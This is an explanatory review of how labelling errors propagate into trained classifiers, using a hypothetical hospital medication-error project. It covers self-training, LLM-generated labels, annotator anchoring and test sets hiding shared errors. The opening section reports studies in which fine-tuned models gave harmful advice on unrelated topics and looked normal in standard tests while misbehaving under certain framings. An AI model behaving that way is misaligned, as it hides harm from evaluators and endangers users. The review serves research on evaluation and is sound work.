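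A model trained on finance answers, 90% of which were wrong, gave harmful replies to unrelated questions 22.5% of the time if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. One such model recommended pouring water on burning oil. When 75% of the answers were wrong, the rates were 9.5% for obvious errors and 5.0% for subtle ones. At 50% or below, both rates were zero. Wrong coding answers had no effect on replies to unrelated questions, whatever their share of the training data, although the paper cites earlier experiments in which training on insecure code did.

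Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety, but their results are less alarming. When 10% of the finance answers in the training data were obviously wrong, none of the model's own finance answers were poor or dangerous. The share rated excellent did fall, from 89% before fine-tuning to 16%. However, the researchers never trained a model on entirely correct answers, so the fall may be due to the fine-tuning itself and not the errors.

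Later work confirms that the damage spreads to other topics and suggests that standard tests can miss it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education made harmful answers much more common. After training on wrong career advice, the model gave harmful answers most often to safety questions, but also gave them in everyday advice about relationships. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of bad security advice and harmless examples. The model looked normal in the usual tests but gave harmful answers when a prompt had a beginner framing, and did so more often as the share of bad advice grew. The zeros that Ouyang and colleagues found at 50% and below may therefore partly reflect their choice of questions.

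These studies used free-text advice, so they provide little evidence about yes/no labels. If the hospital uses an encoder, the model can't give advice. The risk would be more relevant if the network also trained a generative model on pharmacists' written explanations, especially if it later used that model for other work.

### Can a model surpass its teachers?

Under some conditions, a model can do better than whoever labelled its training data. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023, in a setup they called weak-to-strong generalisation, to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model, the teacher, stood in for the people, and the researchers fine-tuned a strong pre-trained model, the student, using only the teacher's predictions. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student at the level of GPT-4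 recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2.

The measure they used is called performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 82%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

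In the entity-recognition tests, the teacher was a much bigger model than the student, but the student could still have done better than its teacher if trained on correct labels. The student's PGR was 0.08 on NoiseBench, −0.04 on OntoNotes, −0.27 on BC5CDR and −0.49 on Wikigold. It recovered almost none of the performance gap on NoiseBench and did worse than its teacher on the other three datasets.

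Averaging explains some of the successes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the records. This happened when the model nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability. If players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one, so choosing it resembles taking a majority vote. An encoder that outputs its most probable label averages out the pharmacists' slips in the same way. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) derived a related result mathematically. A student is more likely to surpass its teacher when its predictions are close to the average of those the teacher might have made.

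*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated experts to study two ways besides averaging that a model can outperform the experts it learns from. In skill selection, the model relies on different experts for the subjects each knows best. In skill generalisation, it combines what they know to answer questions that none of them could. Selection could help the hospital if one pharmacist knows chemotherapy and another knows anaesthetics, provided that each labels the reports in their own field.

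### Which errors a student filters out

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly when a student improves on its teacher in a simple case. The labels are numbers, the score is the average squared error, and the student is a linear model, such as a classification layer on top of a fixed encoder. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error, *I*, that it can express with its own inputs, and filters out the rest, *F*. The student also has its own error, *A*, which would remain even with perfect labels.

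Teacher's error = *I* + *F*

Student's error = *A* + *I*

The student is therefore more accurate than the teacher when *F* is greater than *A*. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and *A* is 2. If the student filters out 4 and inherits 1, its error is 3. If it filters out 1 and inherits 4, its error is 6. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which equally accurate teachers produce one good student and one bad one. The accuracy of the hospital's pharmacists is therefore not enough to predict the model's accuracy.

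A pharmacist's random slip mostly belongs to *F*, because nothing in the text of the report corresponds to it. A habit of labelling missed doses "no" belongs to *I*, because any encoder that can recognise a missed dose can learn the habit. A more capable encoder may copy it more precisely.

Other theoretical work describes when the filtering succeeds:

- **How wrong the teacher is.** Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found conditions in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with half the error produces a student with a quarter of it. They also found conditions with no improvement at all.
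- **How long training lasts.** In a model that Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed, a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training and can lose the benefit later. This matches the phases in BERT.
- **How many labels the teacher provides.** *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds the greatest benefit at an intermediate number and cites experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed the gain.
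- **How similar the two are.** *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studied labels linked to irrelevant features of the data. A student passes on less of the teacher's error when the two represent those features differently.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, proved that a student can improve on its teacher even when the teacher's errors are mostly systematic rather than random. Those errors come from the limits of the teacher's model, and a student with different limits need not share them. The pharmacists' habit is different because it is in the labels and is easy to learn.

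The labels alone can't reveal an error that all the teachers share, because disagreements between teachers show only how they differ from each other. Li and Cai prove this with two hypothetical situations. Each teacher gives the same answers in both, but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first teacher's answers does better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Without some correct labels, any method for telling the situations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

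*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, using the numbers inside the teacher model. Pharmacists' labels come without such numbers. To correct the habit with missed doses, the hospital would need labels from people who don't share it, such as medication-safety specialists from another network. Li and Cai's results suggest that it might not need many. In their setting, the number of labels needed depends on how many questions the teachers' answers leave open, not on the size of the student model.

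## When model output shapes the next labels

The third premise, that training passes on the pharmacists' judgement and not their mistakes, is harder to defend when a model helps produce the training labels. A pharmacist takes about 20 hours to label 600 reports, while a model can label thousands more in minutes. A network that wants a bigger training set could let its model label reports alone, have a larger model label them, or have pharmacists correct a model's suggestions. In all three cases, the labels used to train the next model can contain the previous model's errors.

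### Self-training

In self-training, a model labels new examples and then trains on its own answers, called pseudo-labels. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on the expert labels.
2. Run it on reports that nobody has labelled.
3. Keep the answers to which it gives a high probability, for example 0.9 or more.
4. Add those answers to the training set as if experts had given them, and train a new model.
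5. Repeat until no new reports pass the threshold or the score on separate expert-labelled reports stops rising.

A pseudo-label contains no new evidence about the right answer. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, the pseudo-label is "no", and training on it pushes the probability closer to 1 whether or not "no" is correct.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 600 training reports describe mix-ups between patients. In 45 of them, staff mixed up meals, letters or scans, and the pharmacists correctly answered "no". In the other five, a patient received someone else's medicine, and the pharmacists correctly answered "yes". A model that has learned only what the 50 reports have in common will give "no" a probability of 90% for all of them, just enough to pass the threshold. The network then adds 500 more mix-up reports in the first round and 1,000 in the second, and one in ten of these again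 involves medicine.

| Stage | Labels on all mix-ups | Model's probability of "no" | Wrong labels on medicine mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 45 no, 5 yes | 90% | 0 of 5 |
| After round 1 | 545 no, 5 yes | 99.1% | 50 of 55 |
| After round 2 | 1,545 no, 5 yes | 99.7% | 150 of 155 |

At the start, a few more examples could correct the mistake, because all five labels on medicine mix-ups are right. After one round, most labels on these reports are "no", so even a model that recognised the reports perfectly would learn to answer "no". The pharmacists would have to add 46 correct labels to put "yes" back in the majority, and 146 after the second round. Some versions of self-training replace the pseudo-labels after each round, so later models may undo an early mistake. That wouldn't help here, because the model has grown more confident in "no".

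The threshold can also make a rare answer rarer among the labels that are kept. In a batch of 10,000 reports, 1,000 of which involve a medication error, suppose the model's confidence meets the threshold for 70% of the reports without an error but only 30% of those with one. It will then keep 6,300 reports without an error and 300 with one. The share with an error falls from 10% to under 5%, even if every label kept is right.

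When self-training helps, the benefit comes from the new texts. For example, a model may have learned that "ten times the charted amount" means "yes", and many unlabelled reports containing that phrase may also mention an infusion pump set to the wrong rate. The next model, trained on pseudo-labels for those reports, can connect the pump setting with errors and recognise reports that mention the pump setting but not the phrase. This works if similar reports usually have the same right answer and the first model is already right about most reports of each kind, including the rare kinds.

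The mistakes that pass the threshold should also be random. Under the worst-case bound for random errors, 10,000 pseudo-labels with 5% flipped would be as useful as 8,100 correct ones. But a model's mistakes are seldom random, so the network needs separate expert labels that include the rare kinds of report to check for a pattern.

### A larger model as the labeller

The network could instead give a large generative model the codebook and a few of the pharmacists' examples, have it label 20,000 reports, and train a small encoder on those labels. The encoder would learn the large model's mistakes instead of its own.

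In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) tested this chain on film reviews, product descriptions, political statements and abusive tweets. Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights labelled the training texts after seeing three examples. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on those labels or on the reference labels, five times each. The table gives the average F1 across categories, which counts rare and common categories equally, and the share of test texts that got the same answer in all five runs.

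| Task | F1: reference labels | F1: 3B labels | F1: 7B labels | Same answer: reference labels | Same answer: 3B labels | Same answer: 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Political statements | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 89% | 47% | 77% |

On film reviews, the model's labels were nearly as good as the reference labels. On political statements and tweets, F1 fell by 19 points even with the larger labeller. Accuracy fell by only 12 and 7 points, because performance dropped most in the rare categories. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that both the labeller and the encoder did worst in those categories. This is a concern for the hospital, where "yes" is the rare answer.

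The answers also became less stable. With the 7B labels, only 30% of the political statements got the same answer in all five runs, so a text's label often depended on which run produced the model. A larger labeller didn't reliably fix this, although it made the answers on tweets steadier than the smaller one had.

Performance also levelled off sooner with the model's labels than with the reference labels. Lu and Smith trained on at most 5,000 texts and relied on an earlier study's graph for larger amounts. They explain the plateau by splitting the encoder's error into two parts:

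Error ≈ *D*(*P*, *S*) + average *D*(*S*, *M*)

*P* is the true probabilities of the labels given the text, *S* is the labeller's and *M* is the encoder's. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for using the second set of probabilities when the first set is true. As with biased expert labels, more labels reduce only the second part, by bringing the encoder closer to its labeller. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 and the labeller's is 0.6, the first part stays at 0.23 for that text. Lu and Smith also suggest, but don't prove, that a large first part makes the second part larger, which would explain the instability.

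They tried two remedies with the 7B labels:

- **Replacing uncertain labels.** They substituted reference labels where the labeller was least certain, for the top 5% or 25% of texts. This raised F1 by 2 points on political statements and 5 on tweets, and lowered it by 1 on products. On tweets, the answers became less stable.
- **Replacing inconsistent labels.** They prompted the labeller several times with different examples and substituted human labels wherever its answer changed. This brought F1 to within 1.5 points of the result with reference labels on all three of the harder tasks. On tweets, though, only 77% of the answers were the same in every run, no better than before.

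The second remedy takes a lot of work because the labeller has to read every text several times and people have to label the texts where its labels differ. It also misses any mistake the labeller makes every time.

Qwen2.5 7B is a weak labeller by 2026 standards. Newer models can label better than some of the people a project might otherwise hire. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that a model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and about as good as a senior researcher, but it advises checking this again for every new task.

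In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.6 Flash to label British car adverts. Each advert came with a list of about 150 possible features, and the task was to find the words that mentioned each one. Gemini agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.68 and 0.64). Two other leading models checked 1,445 of the links Gemini made between words and features and rejected about 2%, but nobody checked for links it had missed.

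The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on Gemini's labels alone. It reached an F1 of 68.4% on adverts labelled by Gemini and 55.2% on adverts labelled by people. Compared with a model trained on both human and Gemini labels, it was 2 to 7 points worse on features with at least ten training examples, 8 points worse on rarer ones and 11 points worse on features it had never seen in training. These gaps are approximate because the two models were tested on different adverts, but they again suggest that performance drops most on rare items.

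Part of the 13-point gap between the two scores comes from errors in the human labels. When the researchers checked 60 cases in which the model and the people disagreed, the people were wrong in about a third. The annotators were students, not car experts, and often overlooked a feature that the advert named explicitly. Gemini also influenced the human labels. An earlier version drafted the list of mentions that the students corrected, and Gemini 3.6 Flash later helped decide whose work to discard.

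### People who correct a model's draft

In pre-annotation, a model suggests a label and a person accepts or changes it. Pizzorno's nine rounds of corrections to medieval Latin worked this way. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An anchored person accepts the model's mistakes, which then enter the next training set as human labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change people's labels. In their study, 410 crowdworkers marked themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly 200 from New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted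 on the screen.

The group's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. People also took longer with suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt instead of 54, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels people had made alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own answers were the same in both cases. Llama 3.1's F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Suggestions also changed what the excerpts appeared to show. The number of excerpts labelled with the theme that people based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

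These results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, the crowdworkers agreed only modestly when working alone, and good suggestions might have helped them understand the codebook. But if the hospital trained its next model on assisted labels, that model would be learning largely from the previous model's interpretation.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with definite answers. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

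Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones but also discarded fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

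Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured these attitudes for only 1,230 participants. They also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

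The kind of error mattered much more than the payment or the typing. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. People are therefore likely to fix a model's slips but miss its misreadings of the codebook.

A model's mistake fades over successive rounds unless people usually accept it. Suppose the hospital's model answers "no" for every missed dose and pharmacists review its suggestions. If they accept 17% of these wrong answers, 83% of the new labels on missed doses will be right, and the next model can learn to say "yes". If they accept 69%, as the crowdworkers did with errors that depended on the rules, "no" will still be the most common label, and the next model will learn to suggest it again. Pharmacists who already think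 of missed doses as a nursing matter would accept nearly all of the wrong answers.

### Do experts anchor less?

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), Levy, Agrawal and colleagues asked 18 clinicians, including 14 senior medical students, to mark the medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to an entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000 entries. Some notes came with terms already marked and matched. The clinicians accepted over 99% of the correct suggestions, and the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong matches. Ten of them accepted a match to "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough.

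Experts who saw the software's suggestions were worse at noticing terms it had left out. They marked a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for experts who saw no suggestions. The group without suggestions had only three people, but comparing each person with their own earlier work gives a similar result. The share of such terms they marked fell by 12% on average among people who began to receive suggestions and rose by 4% among the others. In the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions said the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to mark.

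Being skilled at the task did not keep clinicians from accepting wrong matches. One clinician accepted 58% of them despite above-average accuracy in the first part of the study, and the one who accepted the fewest, 8%, had been below average at finding and matching terms. Low-confidence flags made no noticeable difference either. Levy and colleagues caution that a yes/no question might produce different behaviour. The hospital's process would most resemble their study if software flagged the likely medication errors and pharmacists had to find the rest.

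Other evidence on experts is more favourable. In *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists first corrected a model's drafts of cancer records and then relabelled 196 cases without the drafts. Of 93 agreement scores, 72 didn't change, and the average change in kappa was only 0.015. But agreement is an indirect test of anchoring, and the pathologists may have remembered some cases. Suggestions can also save experts a lot of time, which they didn't do for Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), ten experts labelling microscope images took 338 seconds per image on their own and 111 seconds with a computer's draft.

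Experts therefore seem to catch most of a model's wrong suggestions, but the share varies widely between experts, and many projects don't measure it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a system for marking eye damage caused by diabetes that always shows clinicians the model's answer first. The paper acknowledges that clinicians may anchor on a confident mistake, but leaves measuring how often this happens to future work.

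### Labelling before seeing the suggestion

The most direct remedy is to record the expert's answer before showing the model's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the model's answers from the start, while the other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the model's.

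The radiologists who answered first were less influenced by the software. When it flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. The researchers detected no difference in the time the two groups took. But those who answered first hardly used the software, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they and the software had disagreed. The software was more accurate than either group (94%, against 90% and 91%), so they would often have done better to change their minds. On findings where radiologists normally agree, those who answered first scored 66% when the software was wrong and 94% when it was right, compared with 62% and 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain.

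A project can make better use of disagreements between the model and the existing labels by sending them to another person for review. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), from the language-learning company Duolingo, used a model to help choose which sentences to relabel for what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The sample had about twice as many sentences where the model disagreed with the old labels as sentences where it agreed. Annotators judged each sentence before anyone considered the model's output, and a senior expert then reviewed a selection of the remaining disagreements. This concentrates expensive human review on doubtful cases, but it will rarely uncover a mistake that the model and the annotators share.

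For the hospital, the main drawback of labelling reports before seeing a model's suggestions is losing the time those suggestions might have saved. Its 1,600 reports take about 53 hours to label. If suggestions cut that by two-thirds, as they did with the microscope images, they would save about 36 hours, and probably less, since a pharmacist still has to read each report. That is little extra time to spend on labels that will determine half a million answers. Labelling first matters most for the 1,000 test reports, because labels that follow a model's suggestions can't test that model fairly. The oncologists in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* labelled their test cases without seeing each other's answers or any system's output.

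### A share of items with no suggestion

If the network does use suggestions, it can measure their influence by withholding them on some randomly chosen reports. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* while relabelling four large collections of photographs. Annotators usually saw a proposed category for each object, but the researchers also collected a small set of answers without proposals for comparison. The proposals clearly swayed annotators in some collections and had little or no effect in another. A statistical correction removed up to about half of the bias.

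A small comparison set can detect only a large effect. If pharmacists answered "yes" to 10% of 200 reports without suggestions and 5% of 200 others with them, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. Having different pharmacists label the same reports with and without suggestions would be more sensitive, but it means paying to label those reports twice.

### A record of where each label came from

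The network can make these comparisons later only if it records how each label arose. For every label, it should store who gave it and when, the codebook version used, any model suggestion and which model made it, and whether the person saw the suggestion before answering. Levy and colleagues' software saved whether each label was manual or suggested, and *EXACT*, an image-labelling tool, keeps earlier versions of the labels.

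Storing a record of what was on each pharmacist's screen costs almost nothing, but the network has to do it from the beginning because nobody can reconstruct that information afterwards. The record doesn't show which labels are wrong, but it lets the network keep pseudo-labels out of its test set. If a model turns out to have misapplied the codebook, the network can also find every label that model suggested and have pharmacists review those reports again.

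## Why a high test score can hide shared errors

The fourth premise, that the hospital's 1,000 held-out reports will reveal the mistakes its model still makes, can fail because the same pharmacists labelled both those reports and the training reports. If they habitually and wrongly answer "no" to missed doses, both sets of labels contain that error, and the test counts the model's matching answers as correct.

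### Agreement and accuracy

A test score measures only how often the model agrees with the pharmacists. Suppose the pharmacists label 90% of the test reports correctly. The table compares a model whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs with a model that repeats all their mistakes.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Copied mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Model and pharmacists both right | 855 | 900 |
| Only the model right | 95 | 0 |
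| Only the pharmacists right | 45 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 100 |
| Test score | 86% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 90% |

The better model scores 14 points lower because the test marks all 140 of its disagreements with the pharmacists as errors, even though the model is right in 95 of them.

For any yes/no question, the model's true error rate is

*m* = *d* − *e* + 2*s*

Here *d* is the share of reports on which the model and the pharmacists disagree, *e* is the pharmacists' error rate and *s* is the share on which both are wrong. The network can measure *d* and might be able to estimate *e*. It can't measure *s* from the test, because a shared mistake is scored as a correct answer. If the pharmacists are right 90% of the time and the model scores 95% against their labels, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

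A perfect model's score would equal the accuracy of the test labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the phone has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. A score much above that would mean a model was agreeing with labelling errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score. The 97.1% estimate depends on one listener's judgement of 197 clips.

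Missed doses would account for about 20 of the hospital's 1,000 test reports. A model that copied the pharmacists' habit and made no other mistakes would get perfect accuracy, precision and recall in the test while missing a fifth of all medication errors. Because the test would count the 20 missed doses as false alarms, a model that got every report right would score 98% for accuracy and 80% for precision, and a network that chose by test score would pick the first model instead.

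Testing on more reports wouldn't help. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that extra test items generally leave annotators' bias intact, and that a majority vote need not remove it either. The paper is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Adjusting the confidence to fit annotators' labels can make it fit the truth less well. Random slips also matter more in a test than in training, where many of them average out. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) cites research in which models learned well from very inaccurate labels, and contrasts it with the marked distortion that such labels cause in test scores. (If the pharmacists saw a model's suggestions while labelling the test reports, the score is inflated as well.)

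### Two datasets with 42% wrong labels

FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language for stating exactly what follows from what. Researchers use them to test language models, giving a model a point for each formula it writes that is logically equivalent to the reference translation. The MALLS paper describes the dataset's 1,000 test items as checked by people.

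In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues re-examined 275 FOLIO items and the first 100 MALLS test items. Two reviewers with training in logic each checked half the items, then the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS items. Some had misplaced brackets, but most were valid formulas that meant something different from the sentence. The FOLIO figure is high partly because 73 of its items are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong formula makes the whole item wrong.

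The researchers then scored three language models against the original and the corrected formulas.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Every score rose by 11 to 23 points. The wrong labels had also hidden most of Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini on FOLIO, which was 2.5 points with the original formulas and 12.7 points with the corrected ones. But part of the rise may have come from an easier task, because the researchers had also corrected the lists of symbols the models were given to use in each formula.

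The MALLS results also contain shared errors. Gemma matched 66% of the original formulas, but only 58% of the originals were right, so it must have reproduced several wrong ones. Gemma may tend to make mistakes similar to those of GPT-4, which wrote the original formulas, or the flawed symbol lists may have caused Gemma to repeat the errors.

Ambiguity is a separate problem. "Every nurse signed a chart" could mean that all the nurses signed the same chart or that each signed a different one, and a test with a single reference formula marks the other reading wrong. The reviewers considered 18% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items ambiguous.

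### What an overall score leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a single score for the whole test set can hide serious failures. Suppose the hospital's model finds 90 of the 100 medication errors in the test set. The standard error of that share is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The model could therefore be missing between 2,000 and 8,000 of the archive's 50,000 medication errors. If it also raised ten false alarms, its overall accuracy would be 98%, give or take a point, and that narrow margin would hide how uncertain the number of missed errors is.

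The uncertainty is greater for rarer kinds of error. The test set would contain only seven or eight reports in which a patient received someone else's medicine. If it contained seven, a model that finds just two-thirds of such reports would still find all seven about 6% of the time.

*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Salford Royal Hospital in England, much like the network's, that had the problem of rare answers. The researchers had 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded. They fine-tuned Llama 4 to recognise sections graded "perfect" and ran it on 107,000 summaries in 14 minutes. They kept back a tenth of the graded summaries, or about 188, for the test.

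Clinicians had graded 90.3% of the sections on medication changes as perfect, so a random tenth would contain only about 18 that weren't. The model recognised 97.1% of the perfect sections and 73.0% of the others. With only 18 sections, the true rate for the others could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. The reported overall accuracy is 85.4%, which is lower than a model would get by always answering "perfect". The other figures imply an accuracy of about 95%, unless only half of the test sections were perfect. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure agreement among the more than twenty clinicians who did the grading.

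One remedy is to put more of the rare cases in the test set. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) did this by selecting extra radiology reports of bleeding inside the skull. This gives a better estimate of recall, but the precision measured on the test set no longer applies to the archive. If the hospital's model finds 90% of medication errors and wrongly flags 2% of other reports, its precision is 98% on a test set where half the reports are "yes" cases and 83% on the archive.

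The way a project finds its rare cases can also hide some of them. In *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis*, software set aside CT reports that were probably negative, and clinicians skipped those reports in every round of review to save time. If the software misread a report of a returning cancer, the clinicians had no chance to correct it.

Scores for separate groups of items can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. Laya, the encoder that Khan and Misri studied, scored 86.9% overall and at least 90% on six of its seven test sets, but only 74.7% on the seventh, which contained messages in several languages. The hospital could report results by ward and by kind of error, though many of these groups would be too small to give a precise score.

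### Confident learning

Checking every label again is expensive, so several methods pick out the labels most likely to be wrong. Confident learning, from 2021, compares each label with the predictions of a model trained on the other labels. For the hospital's reports, it would work as follows:

1. Divide the labelled reports into five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat until every report has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
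2. Take all the reports labelled "yes" and average the probability of "yes" that the models gave them. This is the threshold for "yes". Calculate a threshold for "no" in the same way from the reports labelled "no".
3. For each report, find the answer whose probability reaches its own threshold. If both do, take the more probable one.
4. If that answer differs from the pharmacist's label, flag the report for review.

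Separate thresholds are useful because models tend to give rare answers lower probabilities. If the threshold is 0.60 for "yes" and 0.95 for "no", a report labelled "no" gets flagged when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, but a report labelled "yes" doesn't get flagged when the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90, because that is below 0.95.

The method depends on most labels of each kind being right. The table shows what would happen with missed doses if the model learned exactly how often pharmacists label them "no".

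| Missed doses labelled "no" | Model's probability of "yes" | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | The wrong "no" labels |
| 70% | 0.30 | None |
| 97% | 0.03 | The few correct "yes" labels |

At 97%, a reviewer who trusted the flags would remove the last correct labels on missed doses.

### An audit that fades as the bias grows

Parikh and colleagues observed this weakness in an experiment with known errors. They adapted confident learning to outlines drawn on images, treating each pixel as an item labelled inside or outside the outline. In 30,000 photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. They measured how much of each group's outlined area the audit flagged as possibly mislabelled.

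The audit worked well at moderate levels of bias. The rate of suspected errors among the women rose from 3.1% with no shrunken outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were shrunken and 15.0% when half were. Among the men, the rate stayed around 3%. The audit also detected that the women's outlines were too small.

When all of the women's outlines were shrunken instead of half, the signal weakened, and the measure of how far the outlines fell short dropped from 6.1% to 2.9%. The model had no correct outlines of women to learn from, so it predicted small ones that matched the labels.

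Ordinary test scores made the model look fairer as it became less fair. The researchers scored the model by overlap, the area that two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover together. As the proportion of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between scores for men and women narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the given labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct outlines.

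The audit has other limits. In one set of skin photographs, it flagged 27.2% of the outlined area as suspect on darker skin and 13.9% on lighter skin before the researchers had added any errors. The audit can't distinguish worse labels on darker skin from harder images. In a set of cell images where the errors affected only about 4% of pixels, the flagged rate barely changed. Someone also has to decide which groups to compare, and the hospital would find nothing about missed doses if it compared only wards.

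### A second model as a critic

Another approach is to have a second model look for mistakes. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled six collections of images, texts and questions about images. A critic model then estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people checked the most doubtful ones. A critic from a different developer usually found mistakes more efficiently than GPT-4o did when checking its own labels, though GPT-4o came close.

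People had to label only 10% to 34% of the items. On five of the six collections, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2 percentage points of models trained entirely on human labels, and on the sixth the gap was 3.3 points. But Lin and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, so they did not measure human mistakes.

Brunello and colleagues used a similar method on labels that were often wrong. A language model judged each logic formula as right, wrong or uncertain and rewrote those it didn't accept. A reviewer would then check the uncertain formulas first, then those judged wrong. With Gemma as the judge, the reviewer would need to check 20% of the FOLIO labels for 90% of them to be right, and 5% of the MALLS labels to reach the same accuracy. A reviewer checking the original labels in random order would need to check 76% of them in both cases.

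The researchers measured these savings with a simulated reviewer who never makes a mistake. Most of the improvement came from Gemma's rewriting. Checking five of the 100 MALLS items can correct at most five of the 42 wrong labels. A project that wanted people to approve every correction would need them to check many more items.

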